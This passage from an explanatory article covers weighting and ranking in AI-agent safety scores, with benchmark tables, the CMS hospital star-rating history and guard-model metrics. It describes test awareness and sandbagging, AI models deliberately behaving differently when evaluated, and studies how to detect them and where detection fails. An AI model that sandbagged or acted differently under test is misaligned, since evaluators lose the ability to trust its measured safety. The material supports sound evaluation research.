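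| Number of signals | Correlation between equally and unequally weighted scores | Correlation between the equally weighted score and average real behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

Without test awareness, the correlation in the middle column would be 0.86 and the one in the last column would be 1. Test awareness therefore makes the choice of weights look less important, but it also makes the score much less valid. Adding signals makes the problem worse, because averaging cancels out agents' separate strengths and weaknesses but leaves the shared error. Signals would also correlate if agents had a general tendency to behave safely, so the evaluator cannot tell from the correlations alone whether that tendency or test awareness is responsible.

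Reweighting can help if awareness affects some signals less than others. For example, a signal from monitoring ordinary use may need much more weight than one from an obvious test. An evaluator could also treat stated awareness as a suppressor and subtract it from the score, but that would miss any awareness the model did not state. It would also reward developers for training models not to mention their awareness, and the correction would then stop working.

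### Looking for unlikely patterns of answers

A total score omits which prompts a model answered safely, and that pattern can reveal that the model is behaving differently in a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with the item response model they had fitted to safety benchmarks. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of answering one prompt safely and a 10 percent chance on another. If the answers are independent, the chance that it passes only the first is 0.95 × 0.90, or 86 percent. The chance that it passes only the second is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. Both patterns give a total of one safe answer, but the second is very unlikely. A person-fit statistic adds up this kind of evidence over all the prompts.

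The researchers imitated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its performance in a test, by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every prompt, in others only to the model's weakest category of harm, and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared. They used 196 HarmBench prompts and set the threshold to flag 10 percent of 171 ordinary models.

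Across three wordings of the instructions, the test flagged between 80 and 100 percent of runs in which the extra caution was selective. It flagged only 35 percent of runs in which the caution applied to every prompt, because such a model resembles an ordinary model that is strict about everything. Comparing a model's estimated strictness with an earlier estimate caught 84 percent of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of runs of each type, but using both gives an ordinary model two chances of a false alarm.

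These figures come from one benchmark, with only 10 or 11 runs for each combination of wording and type. A result of 8 out of 10 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 49 to 94 percent. False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. If one model in 50 sandbagged and the person-fit test caught 90 percent of those that did, about 84 percent of the models it flagged would not be sandbagging.

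The models were also following explicit instructions, and the study did not test any model trained to evade detection. The comparison with an earlier estimate works only if that estimate dates from before the model began adjusting its behaviour, and it cannot by itself distinguish sandbagging from a genuine update. A model that had shown the same extra caution in every test since release would probably pass both checks.

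## How can an evaluator check whether a ranking depends on its weights?

Unlikely patterns of answers can show that a signal is misleading, but they can't be used to check the weights. An evaluator who is satisfied with the signals can check the weights using only the table of scores, and most of the checks need no outcome data. A good first check is to measure how much each signal contributes to the score, because the stated weights are a poor guide to that.

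### Stated weights and actual influence

A signal's influence is its share of the variance of the composite score. For a signal xᵢ with weight wᵢ in the score S, that share is

wᵢ cov(xᵢ, S) / var(S)

The shares add up to 1 because S is the sum of the terms wᵢxᵢ. Psychometricians call this share the effective weight. A signal's covariance with S includes its own variance, so its influence grows with its spread. It also includes the signal's covariance with every other signal, so positive correlations with the others increase its influence and negative ones reduce it.

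Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications have 78 percent of the influence, and teaching and administration have 11 percent each. Standardising the scores makes the three shares equal. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, then even after standardising, publications have only 23 percent of the influence and the other two have 39 percent each.

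A criterion has no influence on the ranking if every model has a perfect score on it. In StoreBench, the simulated clothes shop, all seven models have a perfect score on continuity, so it has no influence despite having 10 percent of the stated weight. Business has 87 percent of the influence, and reliability has 13 percent.

A benchmark's influence can be negative. In the earlier example with two refusal benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark, all standardised and equally weighted, the over-refusal benchmark has an influence of −23 percent. Its score tends to fall when the other two rise, so the total varies less than it would without it.

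Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure. It is the fraction of the score's variance that would disappear, on average, if one signal were held fixed. It is never negative and captures curved relationships, but the values for different signals don't add up to 1. They applied it to six published indices. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20 percent, but only 9 percent of the total importance on this measure. In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of school enrolment, yet fixing either one would have removed more than three-quarters of the variance. All four indicators in that index were so strongly correlated that the weights hardly mattered.

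The largest gap was in the Sustainable Society Index, which has some strongly negative correlations. Two of its five pillars had the same weight, but fixing one would have removed about two-thirds of the variance and fixing the other about a tenth. Paruolo and colleagues also calculated which weights would produce the importance that each index's developers had stated, and found positive weights that did so for only one of the five indices they tried.

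A signal's influence on a ranking can reasonably differ from its weight. If one point of injection resistance is worth as much as one point of refusing harmful tasks, the signal on which agents differ more should have more effect on the ranking. But it's a mistake to say that a score counts three signals equally when one of them produces most of the differences between agents.

### A ranking of 18 models

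Wang and colleagues published scores for 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so an evaluator can try the checks on real data. The table shows eight of the models, with balanced accuracy as the R-Judge score. The last four columns give each model's rank among all 18, first with equal weights and then with weights of 10 percent on R-Judge, 10 percent on InjecAgent and 80 percent on AgentHarm.

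| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Equal, raw | 10/10/80, raw | Equal, standardised | 10/10/80, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.76 | **1** | 4 | **1** | 2 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1** |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
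| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 14 | **1** | 15 | 3 |

With equal weights on the raw scores, Nova Lite and o3-mini lead and Llama 3.1 8B is 14th. The AgentHarm-heavy weights move Llama to first place. On standardised scores, the same weights put it third, just behind o3-mini and Nova Lite. If R-Judge and InjecAgent split the remaining weight equally, Llama reaches first place when AgentHarm's weight is about 77 percent on raw scores, or about 80.5 percent on standardised ones.

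Equal weights on the raw scores give InjecAgent 54 percent of the influence, AgentHarm 29 percent and R-Judge 18 percent. R-Judge's share is small because its scores range only from 0.51 to 0.85. Standardising the scores raises R-Judge's share to 40 percent but lowers AgentHarm's to 19 percent, because AgentHarm correlates negatively with the other two. Giving all three about the same influence would require weighting the standardised scores at roughly 40 percent for AgentHarm and 30 percent for each of the others. If the raw scores are weighted at 80 percent for AgentHarm and 10 percent for each of the others, AgentHarm has slightly more than 100 percent of the influence and the other two have slightly negative shares.

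### Trying many sets of weights

An evaluator can sample thousands of weight sets, rank the agents under each, and record every agent's best and worst rank. This is more thorough than comparing two or three alternative weightings, as several benchmarks do, because such a small sample can easily miss a weighting that changes the result. To sample all non-negative weight sets evenly, the evaluator draws one random number per signal from an exponential distribution and divides each number by their total.

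With only three signals, an evaluator can use geometry to calculate exactly what sampling would estimate. The table uses the standardised scores. Its middle column covers all non-negative weights, including those that put all the weight on one signal. The last column excludes these extremes by requiring at least 20 percent of the weight on each signal.

| Model | Share of all weight sets that put it first | Best and worst rank with at least 20% on each signal |
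|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 65.1% | 1–2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.0% | 1–7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 9–18 |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 2–3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.5% | 4–9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 4–11 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.8% | 9–15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.5% | 5–14 |

Within the narrower range, Nova Lite ranks first under 95 percent of the weight sets and DeepSeek-V3 under the other 5 percent, so a buyer can be fairly confident about the top of this ranking without settling the exact weights. The middle is less certain. Claude 3 Haiku ranks 11th under equal weights, but reasonable weights could place it anywhere from 5th to 14th. An evaluator who published only the equal-weight ranking would leave out that range.

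The range of weights affects these results, so the evaluator should set it before seeing the ranks. A range that covers the weights different experts propose is easier to defend than the full set of possible weights, which includes some that nobody would choose.

An agent ranks first under every non-negative weighting only if no other agent beats it on any signal, since an evaluator could put all the weight on that signal. None of the 18 models meets this condition, because DeepSeek-V3 has the best R-Judge score, GPT-4.1 nano the best InjecAgent score and Llama 3.1 8B the best AgentHarm score.

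An evaluator can also list the agents that cannot rank first under any weighting. There are ten here, and a buyer who wants the top-scoring model can drop them without settling on weights. GPT-4.1 ranks third with equal weights on the raw scores, but it can never rank first because Nova Lite beats it on all three signals. No single model matches or beats Llama 3.1 70B on every signal, but it cannot rank first either, because for any choice of weights some other model has a higher total.

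### The smallest change that reverses a pair

Ranges don't show how close the evaluator's own weights are to a reversal. To find out, take two agents and let dᵢ be the first agent's lead over the second on signal i, which may be negative. The first agent's lead on the composite is

g = w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ

Moving a small amount of weight from signal i to signal j reduces this lead by dᵢ − dⱼ per unit moved. The quickest way to erase it is to take weight from the signal where the first agent's lead is largest and give it to the one where its lead is smallest. The amount needed is

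g / (largest d − smallest d)

If the first signal doesn't have that much weight to give, the evaluator takes the rest from the signal with the next-largest lead.

With equal weights on the standardised scores, Nova Lite leads o3-mini by 0.10 and DeepSeek-V3 by 0.22, but a smaller change in the weights would close the gap with DeepSeek-V3. Moving 16 percentage points of weight from AgentHarm to R-Judge would bring DeepSeek-V3 level with Nova Lite, whereas o3-mini would need 28 points moved from R-Judge to AgentHarm. Nova Lite and o3-mini score similarly on all three signals, so changing the weights has little effect on the gap between them. DeepSeek-V3 scores much better than Nova Lite on R-Judge and worse on the other two.

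GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in sixth and seventh place, would swap if a tenth of a percentage point of weight moved from InjecAgent to AgentHarm. Such a pair is best reported as a tie.

A large reversal threshold doesn't protect against sampling error. InjecAgent used 300 test items, so a score of 0.88 has a standard error of at least 0.019, and Nova Lite's lead over o3-mini on that benchmark is only 0.01. AgentHarm used 44 harmful behaviours. An evaluator should therefore resample the test items as well as the weights, to check whether a different set of prompts could reverse the ranking.

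### Dropping a signal or a developer

Dropping a signal, which sets its weight to zero, shows which results depend on that signal alone. On the standardised scores, Nova Lite stays first without InjecAgent, but DeepSeek-V3 overtakes it without AgentHarm. Without R-Judge, o3-mini leads by a margin too small to be meaningful, and DeepSeek-V3 drops from third to sixth. DeepSeek-V3's high position therefore depends on R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records rather than how the model itself behaves. A buyer who cares only about behaviour has a good reason to prefer Nova Lite or o3-mini.

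An evaluator can test whether the choice of models has shaped the score by dropping all of one developer's models. Meta's three Llama models, for example, have three of the four lowest InjecAgent scores. With equal weights on the raw scores, removing them raises AgentHarm's share of the influence from 29 to 50 percent and lowers InjecAgent's from 54 to 36 percent, so AgentHarm becomes the most influential signal even though the formula hasn't changed.

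The standardised ranking is much more stable. The first six models keep their order when the means and standard deviations are recalculated for the remaining 15. The three signals also have nearly equal influence, at 34, 35 and 31 percent. The Llama models had caused most of the imbalance, because their injection resistance was poor and two of them had very good AgentHarm scores.

### Comparing hand-set weights with fitted ones

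If the evaluator has a criterion for at least some agents, they can also check the hand-set weights against fitted ones, leaving out one developer at a time. For each developer, the evaluator standardises the signals using the other developers' models, fits weights to those models, shrinks the weights towards equal ones and uses them to score the left-out developer's models. The evaluator then pools these predictions and compares them with those from the hand-set weights.

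Leaving out one model at a time isn't enough, because the developer's other models would still be in the fitting data. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) show how much holding out whole groups can change a result. They built a deliberately crude classifier that labels an agent's action safe or unsafe using only the name of the tool it uses. When the test actions came from the same four domains as the training data, the classifier's F1 was 0.901. When they held out one whole domain at a time, it fell to 0.495, because only 17 percent of the actions used a tool that also appeared in another domain. Weights fitted to several models from one developer could similarly reflect patterns specific to that developer's models.

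The 18 models come from eight developers, and leaving out OpenAI's six models leaves 12 for fitting three weights. Suppose the signals could explain half the criterion's variance and the best weights were as unequal as in the earlier examples (c = 0.6). The formula for mixing equal and fitted weights would then put about 62 percent on the equal ones. If even this mixture doesn't clearly predict the criterion better than the hand-set weights do, the data give no reason to abandon the hand-set weights, but there are too few models to show that those weights are right.

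The criterion must also be separate from the signals. Wang and colleagues tested most of these models on jailbreak prompts, but that test, like AgentHarm, measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. Fitting weights to it would so probably give AgentHarm extra weight, even if AgentHarm were no better than the other signals at predicting other kinds of harm.

### Giving every agent its best weights

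Some index builders avoid choosing weights by giving each candidate the weights that suit it best. Economists call this "benefit of the doubt" weighting. For an agent o, it finds

the largest value of w₁x₁ₒ + … + wₖxₖₒ

over all non-negative weights for which no agent in the comparison, including o, scores above 1. Here xᵢₒ is agent o's score on signal i. An agent gets a perfect 1 if some set of weights puts it first, and less than 1 if another agent beats it under every set.

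*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses the method to score how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on AI models. Its three metrics cover how well an organisation reuses stored context and how much it relies on expensive models. Seven organisations got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all their weight on one metric. The paper also compares each organisation with random subsets of its peers, which makes the scores less sensitive to outliers but doesn't stop an organisation from ignoring its weak metrics.

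On raw scores, eight of the 18 models would get a perfect 1, the same eight as in the tables above. Llama 3.1 8B's weight would all go to AgentHarm, and it would tie with Nova Lite. Llama 3.1 70B would get 0.92, with no weight on InjecAgent, where it scored 0.35.

The method is reasonable when candidates may legitimately have different priorities. One government may care more about employment and another about inflation, and neither wants to be ranked by weights chosen abroad. But an AI agent that falls for prompt injection is dangerous to its user whatever else it does well. A developer could also earn a perfect score by excelling on a single signal, probably the one easiest to game.

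A minimum weight on each signal limits the problem. If every standardised signal had to carry at least 20 percent of the total weight, only Nova Lite and DeepSeek-V3 could lead. Benefit of the doubt is more useful for rejecting agents than for ranking them, because if an agent scores badly even with its most favourable weights, its developer cannot blame the evaluator's choice of weights.

### Why US hospitals went back to simple averages

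The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, rates hospitals from one to five stars. Its ratings show what can happen when a public ranking uses weights derived from the data. YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), which a Yale research centre prepared for CMS, describes the original method, which sorted 57 measures into seven groups. Mortality, readmission, safety of care and patient experience each had a fixed weight of 22 percent. The other three groups, which covered the process of care, had 4 percent each.

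Within each group, the weights came from a statistical model in which one hidden quality lay behind all the measures. Measures that correlated more with the others or covered more patients got higher weights, called "loadings". The loadings resembled the weights of a first principal component, which depend only on the signals. They were not learned weights in the usual sense, because nobody fitted them to an outcome.

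PSI-90, a composite of ten complications such as pressure ulcers and falls, dominated the eight measures in the safety group. In the July 2018 calculation its loading was 0.88, while the other seven ranged from 0.003 to 0.20. These loadings depended heavily on how the scores were weighted. When YNHHSC/CORE used the same hospitals and results but weighted the scores by their confidence intervals instead of by patient numbers, PSI-90's loading fell to 0.14 and two infection measures had the highest loadings, at 0.35.

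The loadings could also jump between releases. YNHHSC/CORE tried replacing PSI-90 with its ten components and splitting the group into surgical and medical safety. In the surgical group, the loading for complications of hip and knee replacements rose from 0.42 in July 2017 to 0.98 in December 2017, then fell to 0.43 in July 2018.

CMS calculated new ratings for July 2018 but decided not to publish them because they had shifted more than it expected. Between December 2017 and July 2018, 152 of 3,630 hospitals (4.2 percent) moved by two stars or more, compared with only 1.9 percent between July and December 2017. CMS had kept the same rating method but updated some measures, including PSI-90, which received new data, medical codes and component weights. *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned it would drop from five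 stars to three. Rush analyzed the ratings and attributed the drop to a shift in emphasis between PSI-90 and hip and knee complications.

At a 2019 CMS meeting, some hospital administrators complained that their stars could change when their performance had not. Others defended the model. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings Listening Session Meeting Summary Report* (2019), one administrator pointed out that it made the ratings harder to game, since hospitals could not easily tell which measures to concentrate on. This is the usual argument for keeping weights secret. The usual drawback also applied, because hospitals couldn't predict whether a real improvement would raise their rating.

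An expert panel supported simple averages in September 2020 (NQF, 2020), and CMS (2020) adopted them that December for the 2021 ratings. Quality Reporting Center's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings on Care Compare* (2021) explains that each safety measure counts for 12.5 percent of the safety group if a hospital reports all eight. If only PSI-90 is missing, the other seven count for 14.3 percent each. The outcome and patient experience groups each kept a weight of 22 percent, and a merged process group got 12 percent. CMS therefore uses equal weights within groups and expert weights between them. For a hospital that reports everything, PSI-90 now accounts for 2.75 percent of the stated weight.

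Half the hospitals kept the same number of stars under the new method, and 45 percent gained or lost one. This result can't be attributed to the averages alone, because CMS also began comparing hospitals only with others that report the same number of measure groups. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) found that ratings were still volatile under the new method for hospitals reporting few measures, especially small and rural ones.

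CMS had no criterion that could show whether simple averages identify better hospitals more accurately, but it gained a formula that any hospital can reproduce. Stability alone would have been a poor goal, since averaging each hospital's new score with its old one would have cut the 152 large shifts to 15 without improving the weights. All three of CMS's advisory groups opposed this blending of scores, and patient representatives warned that old data could mislead people.

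AI evaluators who derive weights from the correlations between signals would face the same problem with far less data. In Wang and colleagues' table, R-Judge and InjecAgent correlate at 0.56 across the 18 models but at only 0.20 without the three Llama models. Removing that one developer's models would substantially change a principal component fitted to this panel.

### What counts as one case

A score can also contain weights that don't appear in its formula, because the choice of what counts as one case affects how much each interaction matters. Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined TS-Guard, a model that judges whether an agent's action is safe before the agent takes it, on a dataset of 731 actions from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions had an average of 7.29 actions each, and the 125 harmless ones had 1.65. If every action counts equally, a harmful interaction therefore has,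 on average, more than four times the weight of a harmless one.

TS-Guard's F1 was 0.902 when counted by action. It dropped to 0.719 when Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction the same weight, although the guard's decisions were the same. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.754 to 0.776.

Harmful cases make up 72 percent of the actions but only 37 percent of the interactions, so a guard that blocked everything would have an F1 of 0.836 by action and 0.535 by interaction. TS-Guard's lead over such a guard grows from 0.07 by action to 0.18 by interaction, so the drop in its F1 doesn't mean that it is worse than it seemed.

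Changing the unit of counting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one guard catches 95 percent of harmful cases and lets through 60 percent of harmless ones, while another catches 85 percent of harmful cases and lets through 85 percent of harmless ones, and these rates are the same for actions and interactions. The first guard has the higher F1 when cases are counted by action (0.902 to 0.891), but the second does when they are counted by interaction (0.806 to 0.718).

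Someone who wants to know how often a guard will wrongly interrupt an agent should count actions, while someone who wants to know how many tasks will go wrong should count interactions. If the ranking changes with the unit, the evaluator should publish both results, because adjusting the weights between signals can't determine which one a buyer needs.
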